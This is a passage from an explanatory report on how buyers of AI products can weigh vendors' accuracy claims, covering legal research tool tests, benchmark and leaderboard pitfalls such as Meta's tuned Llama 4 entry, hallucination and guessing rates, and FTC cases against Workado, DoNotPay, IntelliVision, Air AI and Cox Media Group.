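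The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85% of the available credit but met every requirement, with valid sources, on only 43% of the questions. A vendor could advertise either number. If each of nine points had an independent 85% chance of being right, only 23% of answers would be fully right. The model did better than that because its errors were concentrated in some of the answers. Without search tools, it got 9% fully right, which again supports the vendors' view that retrieval matters.

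| Test | Products | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues, 2024 | Three from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters | A true answer with sources that support it | 65% |
| Vals AI, 2025 | Three specialist products and ChatGPT | Points for accuracy, with partial credit | 81% |
| Afane and colleagues, 2026 | Two 50-state tools | The right yes or no | 64% |
| Drozdov and colleagues, 2026 | 13 general models | Every required point, with valid sources | 43% |

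Each test used different products, questions and scoring, so the last column does not show that legal AI got better in 2025 and then worse. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research on legal AI, describes the same problem across the field. Studies appear slowly, measure different tasks and test particular tools at one moment, while the products keep changing. A firm choosing between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw today has no recent, independent test of both on ordinary research questions.

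### Contracts that forbid publishing

Some software contracts forbid customers from publishing test results without the vendor's permission. People in the industry call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s his team published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly, and Oracle responded by adding a ban on publishing such tests to its licence. Other database companies copied the ban.

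Such a clause lets customers test the software but bars them from sharing the results, which is especially harmful when errors are rare. A hospital that checks 300 AI summaries and finds no severe error can rule out only severe error rates above 1%. If 1,000 hospitals did the same and shared their results, they would together have the 300,000 summaries needed to test a claim like Pieces'. Under a ban, each hospital would have only its own 300, while the vendor could combine the results of every customer that reported back to it.

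The ban also skews the information buyers get. The vendor can still publish its own favourable tests, and satisfied customers will easily get permission to praise the product. A law firm that found many errors may quietly cancel, and the next firm will start with the same marketing material.

Vendors have a reasonable case for some control over the publication of test results. A rival could publish a rigged comparison, or a customer could test an old version or set the product up badly, which is what Epic said about Michigan's test of its sepsis model. A contract can deal with this without giving the vendor a veto, by requiring the customer to state the version, date and method and to give the vendor time to reply.

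Before signing a contract, a buyer should check whether it bans publishing test results, especially if nobody outside the vendor has tested the software. No such ban was central to the Pieces settlement or the Stanford study, and the restriction that Magesh and colleagues cite in LexisNexis's terms concerns automated access. Even without a ban, a vendor can get much of the same benefit by refusing access to outsiders, as Thomson Reuters did at first, or by withdrawing from a comparison after seeing its score.

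### How law firms find out

Many lawyers have learned about hallucinations through court cases. In 2023 a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. According to Vals, more than 370 court filings worldwide had been reported by October 2025 to contain invented citations or wrong legal analysis from AI. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing such material in April 2026. According to Afane and colleagues, most of the reported cases involved consumer chatbots rather than commercial research products.

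That could mean that the commercial products are safer, and for invented cases they probably are. But lawyers are more likely to be caught for some errors than for others. The opposing lawyer will look up the cases cited in a court filing, and the first search will expose an invented one. If a case is real but doesn't say what the filing claims, someone has to read the decision to notice the problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that testers should check whether each source supports the claim attached to it, under the right court's law and on the right date.

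The vendors' promise of real, linked citations addresses the error that courts notice most easily, which is citing cases that do not exist. Lawyers who pay for the specialist tools still encounter real cases that the AI has misdescribed. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might say that the state's courts are split and cite a case, but "when you read the case", it does not say what the AI claimed.

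## Firms choosing general models by their test scores

General-purpose models can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. A firm choosing one has dozens of recent test results to go on, unlike a law firm comparing research tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish tables of benchmark scores when they launch a model, and outside testers publish more. The firm may have only weeks to choose, so it often starts with the scores.

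*More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces benchmarks back to tests of computer hardware, which helped buyers choose among a growing number of machines. Benchmarks can still help buyers choose among AI models if they know what produced a score.

### What goes into a score

A test score comes from one set of tasks, one marking rule, and one version of a model running with particular settings and tools. Changing any of these can move the score by more than the gap between two rival products' scores.

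GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, has 100 tasks in which a model must answer from long professional documents. An answer earns credit only if it meets all of about 13 requirements. In September 2026, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 33.2%. As in the legal research tests, the score would have been much higher with partial credit.

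Astra also has several effort levels, which control how much computing it uses on a question. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the average task in its general index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, cost $0.82 at the lowest level and $3.26 at the highest. OpenAI notes that its launch scores are the best the model achieved at any level, so a firm that runs Astra on a cheaper setting will probably get lower scores.

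Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of Astra's launch page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* and found that several scores changed within hours. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead was about 10, 20 or 15 points, depending on when a buyer looked. Some other changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said that most results vary by a few points with the exact version, tools and test run.

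Some differences are much bigger than a few points.

| What differed | Model and test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools given to the model | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores unfamiliar environments | 63% | 99.9% |
| Effort level | GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, a hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| Tests that make up the index | GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index | 53 | 57 |

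Customers could not buy the effort level used for Sol's 11.5% result, and OpenAI said it might go back to the lower figure. Astra's index score rose between September and October 2026, after Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's component tests.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch announcement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two answers. The score put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

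Firms could not download the version that earned that rank, because Meta had tuned it separately for conversation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the tuned version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then ranked the released model 32nd, below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

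Meta's announcement included the words "experimental chat version", but few readers would have guessed from them that the downloadable model would rank 30 places lower. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and LMArena promised to update its own policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

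Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page that scores the released model on an index of many benchmarks, ranks it 15th of the 101 models the institute was tracking at the time of release. A firm that chose Llama 4 because it placed second would have got a decent model, but not one of the best.

### How votes become ranks

On LMArena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Ranking models by the share of contests they win would be unfair to those that faced strong opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves for rating players in sports and online games. It gives each model a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. With ratings *R*, and leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is

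1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. LMArena publishes the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes.

Small gaps in rating mean little. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered two identical copies of a model and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the copies. Even if a 17-point lead were real, the higher-rated model would win about 52% of contests, so a firm would hardly notice the difference in use.

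Votes also measure which answer people prefer, and that may not be the correct one. Someone who asks about a tax rule often doesn't know the answer, and may vote for a confident, well-presented mistake. Popularity with voters is relevant to a firm choosing a model to chat with its customers, but much less relevant to one that wants invoices checked.

### Twenty-seven private versions

LMArena also let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. For January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta (all in the run-up to Llama 4), 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from universities.

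Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If a company enters 27 identical copies, each with a 20-point margin of error, the highest-scoring copy will on average score about 20 points above its true rating. Real versions differ in quality, so the gain should be larger. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain, but their paper puts it at about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for ten versions in another.

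Some of that gain is legitimate. Companies normally build several versions and sell the best, and customers benefit if that version really is better. But any gain due to luck disappears once the model is in use, and a buyer who sees one published score can't tell how much of it was luck. Makers of legal software who could withdraw from Vals AI's comparison after seeing their results had a similar advantage.

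The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not show how much of the 1417 score came from picking the best version. A drop from second to 32nd place looks too large to be luck, and Meta's tuning for conversation probably explains most of the drop.

Companies whose models appear often on the leaderboard also learn what its visitors ask. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on leaderboard-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks barely improved. A company could climb the ranking this way without making its model more useful to an insurer or an engineering firm.

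Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to its operators in November 2024. The next month LMArena promised in a published policy to show models to voters at consistent rates. Singh and colleagues then found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while Reka's never exceeded 3.3%. Cohere has a commercial interest in the complaint, but that does not affect the result with the two identical copies, which anyone could repeat.

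### Memorised questions and missing error bars

A model's training data may include the questions it is tested on, because many benchmark questions are on public websites and companies train models on much of the web. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. The researchers consider such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith.

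Testers have responded by keeping questions or answers private, and such tests have made up 60% of Artificial Analysis's index since October 2026. The company also compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in its test of factual knowledge. If models had memorised the public questions, they would do better on those, but their average score was 0.2 points lower on them, so memorisation does not seem to have distorted that test.

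Hiding the questions prevents a buyer from checking whether they resemble its own work. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, includes both LMArena and companies that write secret tests among the evaluators who conceal part of what they do.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model reached the ceiling of three benchmarks, with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100%. Once several models score near 100% on a test, buyers can no longer use it to rank them, although it still shows that any of them can do that kind of task.

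Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading academic conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Maths contests that don't allow calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so their results are a poor guide to how well a model handles the awkward figures in a company's accounts. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without academic publication, including many that buyers now see.

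An index that averages many tests can also hide the result a buyer needs. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee showed that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Artificial Analysis gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of its index each. Those weights will match few firms' needs, and Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not suit every use.

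Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests, so buyers often have to judge for themselves whether a lead is real. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in which a model works through a computer's command line. In September 2026, Astra scored 59%, Fable 5.1 scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40%. Astra's lead over Fable is fewer than five tasks, and it could vanish with a different 66 tasks of the same kind, since each score could easily be 12 points higher or lower. Astra's 19-point lead over Sol is much more likely to hold.

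The same tester can also get different results for the same model. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 33.2% for Astra on GDP.pdf, then 31% five days later. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that when it switched to a new AI grader in August 2026, most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. In October, only one point separated the top two models.

### How often a model guesses

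A firm that wants a model to answer customers' questions also needs to know what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software, which models answer without searching the web. A reply can be correct, partly correct or incorrect, or the model can decline to answer. The company defines its "hallucination rate" as

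incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + declined).

This is a guessing rate. Of the questions the model failed to get right, it is the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. The share of all replies that are wrong is lower.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Combining this score with a model's accuracy or guessing rate gives its approximate results for 1,000 questions. The table shows these results for three leading models at high or maximum effort.

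| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 174 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 586 | 46 | 368 | 11% |

Opus 5.5 scored 59 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on an index of general ability in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But Opus gave almost four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 on the index and guessed on 59% of the questions it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 in October and guessed on only 4% of those it did not get right.

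A buyer who looks only at the index will hardly see these differences, because the guessing rate counts for 5% of it. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 48 points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this makes a difference of only 2.4 points on the index. Ontario's scribe tender also gave accuracy little weight.

Which model suits a firm depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 1,000 questions, Opus gives 67 more right answers than Carbon and 127 more wrong ones. If declining a question does no harm, Opus is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for a marketing team collecting ideas that someone will check, but it is unlikely to be true for an insurer telling customers what their policies cover.

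A firm needs to see a model's accuracy beside its guessing rate, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, while one that answered 99% of questions correctly and guessed the rest wrongly would have a rate of 100%. These models answered from memory. A firm that connects one to its own documents should get fewer wrong answers, as the tests of legal tools showed, but it would still need to check what the model does when the documents don't contain the answer.

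As with legal software, two hallucination rates may measure quite different things. In September 2026 OpenAI's launch page gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, using an earlier edition of its test, reported 51% and 92% for the same models. Both found that Astra was much better than Sol. But a firm that compared OpenAI's 4.2% for Astra with Artificial Analysis's 11% for Carbon would conclude that Astra guesses less than Carbon, when it guesses far more. OpenAI's page also showed 2% for Astra for a time before returning to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document gave "barely any details" of the test and omitted even the number of questions.

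### What practitioners do with scores

In September 2024 Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the US who worked with AI models in research, product development or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, and bad scores influenced them more than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Academics often treated a higher score as success in itself, but people who built products or advised on policy rarely thought a score was enough to decide whether a model was good enough to use.

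A software developer said he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark. He added that anyone who read the questions in MMLU, a popular exam-style test, would find many irrelevant or wrong. A senior engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. One company's technology chief said no benchmark covered the kind of data his customers cared about, so his staff checked the model's output by hand.

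The models have changed completely since then, but the interviewees' main complaint was that benchmark tasks differ from real work, and better models don't fix that. The sample is small, the researchers recruited part of it through their own contacts, and most interviewees were technical specialists. A purchasing manager who can't read the benchmark questions critically may rely on headline scores much more than they did.

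That manager will also see independent scores mainly through vendors. In a June 2026 talk, *State of the AI Model Landscape* (Conffab, 2026), a co-founder of Artificial Analysis said that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all cited its results in recent launches. The scores are independent, but a vendor will naturally quote the tests on which its model did well. A buyer can look up the other results on the tester's own site.

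### When a score can narrow the choice

Benchmarks are most useful for narrowing a list of candidate models. A firm that needs a coding assistant could reasonably have dropped GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra scored 19 points higher on Terminal-Bench. One tester ran both models on the same tasks, the gap was larger than chance would easily produce, and the tasks resembled the firm's work. The 7-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 was too small to rule out either.

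The firm should also check that it can buy the model version and effort level that produced the score. If the test's tasks differ from the firm's own, a large gap in scores can still help it decide which model to look at first, but is a poor reason to reject the lower-scoring one. For example, Artificial Analysis's index is mainly in English, so a firm with multilingual customers can learn little from it about how well a model would serve them.

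For some uses, a separate limit makes more sense than an index ranking. The insurer might exclude every model with a guessing rate above 20%, however high it ranks, and then compare the rest on accuracy. Of the three models in the table above, only Gemini 4 Carbon would pass. Supply Ontario has similarly agreed to minimum scores for future tenders.

A firm can seldom use public scores to choose between the last few models on its shortlist, and the rankings change quickly. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026 with a score of 53, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late October, and Claude Fable 5.2 led by mid-November. A firm that takes three months to sign a contract will probably not end up with the top model, but the difference may not matter much. It can test the shortlisted models on its own work and compare their prices. At the time of the September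 tie, Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task and Astra cost $3.26.

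## The Federal Trade Commission's cases against false AI claims

A US vendor can sell most kinds of AI software without testing it, but federal law requires the vendor to have evidence before advertising how well the software works. The FTC enforces that rule. Since September 2024 it has brought about a dozen cases over AI products, including the one that ended in the order against Evolv.

### Express claims, implied claims and evidence

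Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that a company deceives its customers if it says something, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead a customer who acts reasonably. The statement or omission must also be important enough to affect what the customer does. The agency need not prove that anyone was misled, and it presumes that claims about a product's safety or effectiveness are important.

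An express claim states a fact outright, while an implied claim is what reasonable customers will infer from the advert as a whole. A company that tells marketers its software is "98% accurate" expressly claims that accuracy and implies that the figure holds for marketing copy. If reasonable customers could understand an advert in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

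A vendor of legal research software that defends "hallucination-free linked legal citations" as literally true would therefore have to consider what a lawyer would reasonably take the words to mean. The vendor's best defense would be that the FTC judges an advert by the audience it addresses. The agency expects doctors reading a drug advert to know more than the public, and it might expect lawyers to know that they must read a case before citing it.

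The FTC is less willing to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. Hospitals and schools buy AI rarely, pay a lot for it, and have little ability to judge it. By the same reasoning, vendors' claims to them need more policing.

*Substantiation* is the evidence a seller must hold before making a factual claim about a product. The FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for such a claim before the advert runs. It reasons that anyone who makes an objective claim implies having grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A company can therefore break the law by making an unsupported claim that later turns out to be true. The agency may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be,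 but that evidence does not excuse the company.

A company that advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. For other claims, the evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A false claim about a sepsis alarm can lead to deaths, so its maker should need stronger evidence than the maker of a tool that suggests headlines. Checking the 300,000 hospital summaries needed to support an error rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too expensive, but a vendor could instead advertise the rate that its evidence does support.

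### Workado's 98%

The clearest case about accuracy is the one against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, which sold software for writing marketing copy. From November 2022 its website also offered an "AI Content Detector" that marked each sentence red, orange or green to show how likely it was that AI had written it. The company advertised 98% accuracy, and later 98.3%, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It claimed to have trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. Unlimited use cost $49 a month.

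According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or adjusted the model behind the detector. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it to tell research abstracts written by people from those written by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from the other AI programs in Workado's advert.

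The students had also tested their model on different kinds of text and published the results. Workado ran no tests of its own. It took the 98.3% figure from the students' results for academic writing and ignored their results for other kinds of text.

| What the students tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Academic text, accuracy | 98.3% |
| Other text, part human and part AI, accuracy | 74.5% at best |
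| AI-written text that was not academic, share caught | 53.2% |

The last two rows matter most for the marketers who bought the tool. In its press release, the FTC called the last figure an "accuracy rate" of 53% from "independent testing", and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The testers were independent of Workado, but they had developed the model themselves. The 53% is also a sensitivity, not an accuracy rate, because it leaves out how the model handled human-written text.

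If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human ones, while a coin toss would have identified only half. The complaint is more careful than the press release. It compares the detector to a coin toss only for users who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would pass as human. The press release's exaggeration was unnecessary, since even 74.5% is far below 98.3%.

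Some of Workado's customers wanted to hide their use of AI. The company offered to rewrite the sentences its detector had flagged, and one advert promised to "transform AI text into undetectable AI content". A buyer who knew the model's name could have looked up the students' results, which were already public, and learned more about the detector from them than from anything on that page.

### From complaint to final order

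FTC staff investigated Workado and drafted a complaint. The company then signed a consent agreement, in which it accepted an order without admitting or denying the allegations. In April 2025 the commissioners voted 3–0 to accept the agreement provisionally. They published a summary in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 2 May and took public comments until 2 June. They received two comments and issued the final order on 21 August.

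That was 33 months after Workado first made the claims and 14 months after it stopped. Once an order is final, each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Workado for 20 years from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Workado must keep its test data, a record of how it kept training data out of the tests, its reasons for thinking the test data suit the way customers will use the product, and any evidence that contradicts its claims. A careful buyer would ask a vendor for the same documents, but the order requires Workado to show them only to the FTC.

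In their comments, two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require Workado to submit its detector to outside testers. The second group also wanted the company to publish the detector's performance on its website and tell customers they could cancel. The FTC replied that the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a requirement that the company post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such requirement, although one of its definitions still mentions a provision called "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The agency told the two groups that it had not modified the order after the comments, so the requirement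 was probably cut from an earlier draft. The requirement would have been more useful to buyers than any of the terms that remained.

Workado paid nothing, but it had to tell its subscribers by email that it had claimed 98% accuracy and that, in the agency's view, it lacked proof. The email did not include the 74.5% or 53.2% figures, and it invited customers to keep using the tool to improve their writing.

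### What it means for schools

Workado did not sell mainly to schools, but the complaint gives a student wrongly accused of cheating as an example of the harm a bad detector can do. Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 100 of them. The table compares the accuracy Workado advertised, assuming it applied equally to human and AI text, with the students' figures for non-academic text.

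| | As advertised | On text that was not academic |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays caught | 98 | 53 |
| AI-written essays missed | 2 | 47 |
| Students wrongly accused | 15 | 38 |
| Accusations that are right | 87% | 58% |

Even at 98.3%, about one accusation in eight would be false. If only 20 students had used AI, a detector with the lower figures would catch 11 of them and accuse 41 who had done their own work. Neither column shows how well the model would do on school essays, which differ from research abstracts and blog posts, and nobody appears to have tested it on them.

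A school will struggle to learn about these errors from experience. Innocent students will deny cheating, but so will most guilty ones, so denials don't help a teacher tell a false alert from a true one. The essays that the detector misses look like honest work.

Schools can test a detector cheaply before buying it, however, by running it on essays, with names removed, that students handed in before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A detector that wrongly flags 4.2% of human work, as the students' results suggest Workado's did, would flag about 13 of 300 such essays. Staff could then generate answers to the same assignments with the chatbots that students use now, reword some of the answers, and count how many the detector catches. They should look separately at essays by students still learning English, since an average can hide a high error rate for a small group.

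Even a detector that did well in both tests would be a poor basis, on its own, for punishing anyone. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of honest essays, it would flag about 200 a year at a school that checked 20,000 of them.

### A robot lawyer and a face scanner

The FTC announced its first group of AI cases, Operation AI Comply, in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company promised that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer, and that it would replace the $200 billion legal industry. *The FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions Against Certain Businesses*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, notes that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as human lawyers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

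In principle, a company can easily test a claim like this by giving the same legal problems to its chatbot and to several lawyers, then having other lawyers grade the answers blind. Vals AI did much the same for legal research tools a year later.

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software used in home security systems and other products. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and had been trained on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had images of only about 100,000 people and had used computers to generate variations of those images. The agency also said the company lacked evidence that a photograph could not fool its system.

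Buyers could have checked the accuracy claim against results published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that tests facial recognition software from many companies. IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the 100 best the agency had tested, and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision paid nothing, but it agreed not to make claims about accuracy or bias without proper testing.

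### Air AI and Cox Media Group

Air AI sold business coaching along with a talking AI agent called Odin, which it said could replace sales staff. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) reports that the company claimed Odin could hold long, human-sounding phone conversations with "infinite memory" and act on its own across more than 5,000 applications. The FTC alleged in August 2025 that Odin often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address. Customers had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask, and some lost as much as $250,000.

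Anyone could have found most of these faults by asking Odin to phone them and book a meeting. DLA Piper, a law firm that tracks the agency's AI cases, thinks the Air AI case may be the first consumer protection case over claims about AI agents or replacing employees. Everything-PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?* reports that Air AI had settled by October 2026.

Cox Media Group, a broadcaster and marketing company in Atlanta, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. It said AI picked out relevant conversations from people's phones and other smart devices, then directed adverts to people near the business who had "opted in". The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data, and that Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. It also alleged that the lists did not match the areas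 customers had asked for.

People had supposedly consented by accepting the terms of service when they installed an app. The agency pointed out that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, it would itself have been illegal. A small business could not have inspected the technology, but it could have asked how millions of people had agreed to let an advertiser listen to them at home.

On 27 August 2026 the FTC (2026) announced final orders that require the three firms to pay a total of $930,000. Cox owes $880,000 and the others $25,000 each, and the money will go to Cox's customers. All three must stop misrepresenting their services. Workado's order goes further and also bans claims made without evidence. According to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026), the firms began selling the service in 2023 and had largely stopped by mid-2024, two years before the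 orders.

### Twelve cases or thirteen

The law firm DLA Piper called Air AI the FTC's 12th AI-washing case in August 2025 and Cox the 13th in May 2026. It counts from the start of 2024 and treats the three complaints over Active Listening as one case. Counting from the launch of Operation AI Comply on 25 September 2024 gives 12 cases through Cox.

| Who was deceived, according to the FTC | Cases | Number |
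|---|---|---|
| People who paid for a business opportunity or coaching | Ascend Ecom, Empire Holdings, FBA Machine, Click Profit, Growth Cave, Air AI | 6 |
| Businesses and writers who bought a tool or service | Workado, Cox Media Group, IntelliVision | 3 |
| Members of the public | DoNotPay, Rytr (whose users' reviews could mislead shoppers) | 2 |
| Schools | Evolv | 1 |

DLA Piper counted seven business-opportunity and coaching cases up to Air AI, one more than the table, probably because its count starts earlier. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) reports more than a dozen new cases in 2025 alone, but DLA Piper counted four by late August of that year. Fleischaker's figure looks like the total since 2024.

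In the business-opportunity cases, sellers promised that AI would run an online shop or course and bring in money. These cases have little to do with how well AI works. For example, DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) reports that Growth Cave said its software would automate "nearly 100%" of setting up a course, but users had to upload adverts and enter messages by hand.

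DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) says that seven of the last eight cases involved claims to other businesses. Three of the eight were business-opportunity or coaching schemes, so the seven must include at least two of these. Many of the schemes' victims were individuals hoping to start a business, so the figure doesn't show that the agency now mostly protects companies that buy software.

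Only the Evolv case concerned schools, and none of the FTC's cases concerned a hospital or a public agency. The closest case involving hospitals is Texas's settlement with Pieces. One likely reason for the small number is that the FTC depends heavily on complaints. A school usually doesn't know when its scanner has missed a knife, so it is less likely to complain than someone who has lost $250,000 on a coaching scheme. Vendors also make many of their claims to large institutions in private presentations and bids, where the FTC can't see them. An institution that does discover a problem may prefer to negotiate with the vendor or keep quiet about a bad purchase.

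### What an order does for a buyer

An FTC order mostly restricts what a company says afterward. Workado, Evolv and IntelliVision paid nothing. Other companies agreed to large sums that they will not pay in full. The operators of Click Profit, which promised online stores run by an "AI-backed bot", agreed to proposed orders with judgments of $7.3 million and $13.6 million, partly suspended, and a ban on selling business opportunities.

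The sums are small partly because the FTC has limited legal means of recovering money. Because of the *AMG* ruling, it cannot get money for customers through a suit like the one against Evolv. DLA Piper explains that if Cox had not settled, the agency would have had to win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court for the money. The administrative route has also become less certain, because in March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that the agency had issued against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, after an in-house deceptive advertising case. PPC Land notes that the ruling does not obviously affect orders that companies agree to. It may still affect their terms, because a company that expects to do well in a contested case has less reason to offer much in a settlement.

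A vendor that makes an unsupported claim faces little financial risk from the FTC for a first offence. The penalty of up to $53,088 per violation applies once the company is under an order, so it deters repeat offences far more than first ones.

The orders also come late for anyone who has already bought the product. A marketer who subscribed to Workado's detector in the autumn of 2023 and kept the subscription would have paid for nearly two years before the final order and got nothing back. Only some of Evolv's customers got the right to leave a contract. Most of the other products were subscriptions or one-off purchases, so a right to cancel would have been worth less to their buyers than a refund.

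The complaints may help buyers more than the orders do. They are public, and they often describe the evidence in more detail than sales documents do. A school considering an AI detector can learn from the complaint against Workado that the company used someone else's model, trained on a different kind of writing. The school can then ask its own vendor who built its model and what kind of writing it was trained on.

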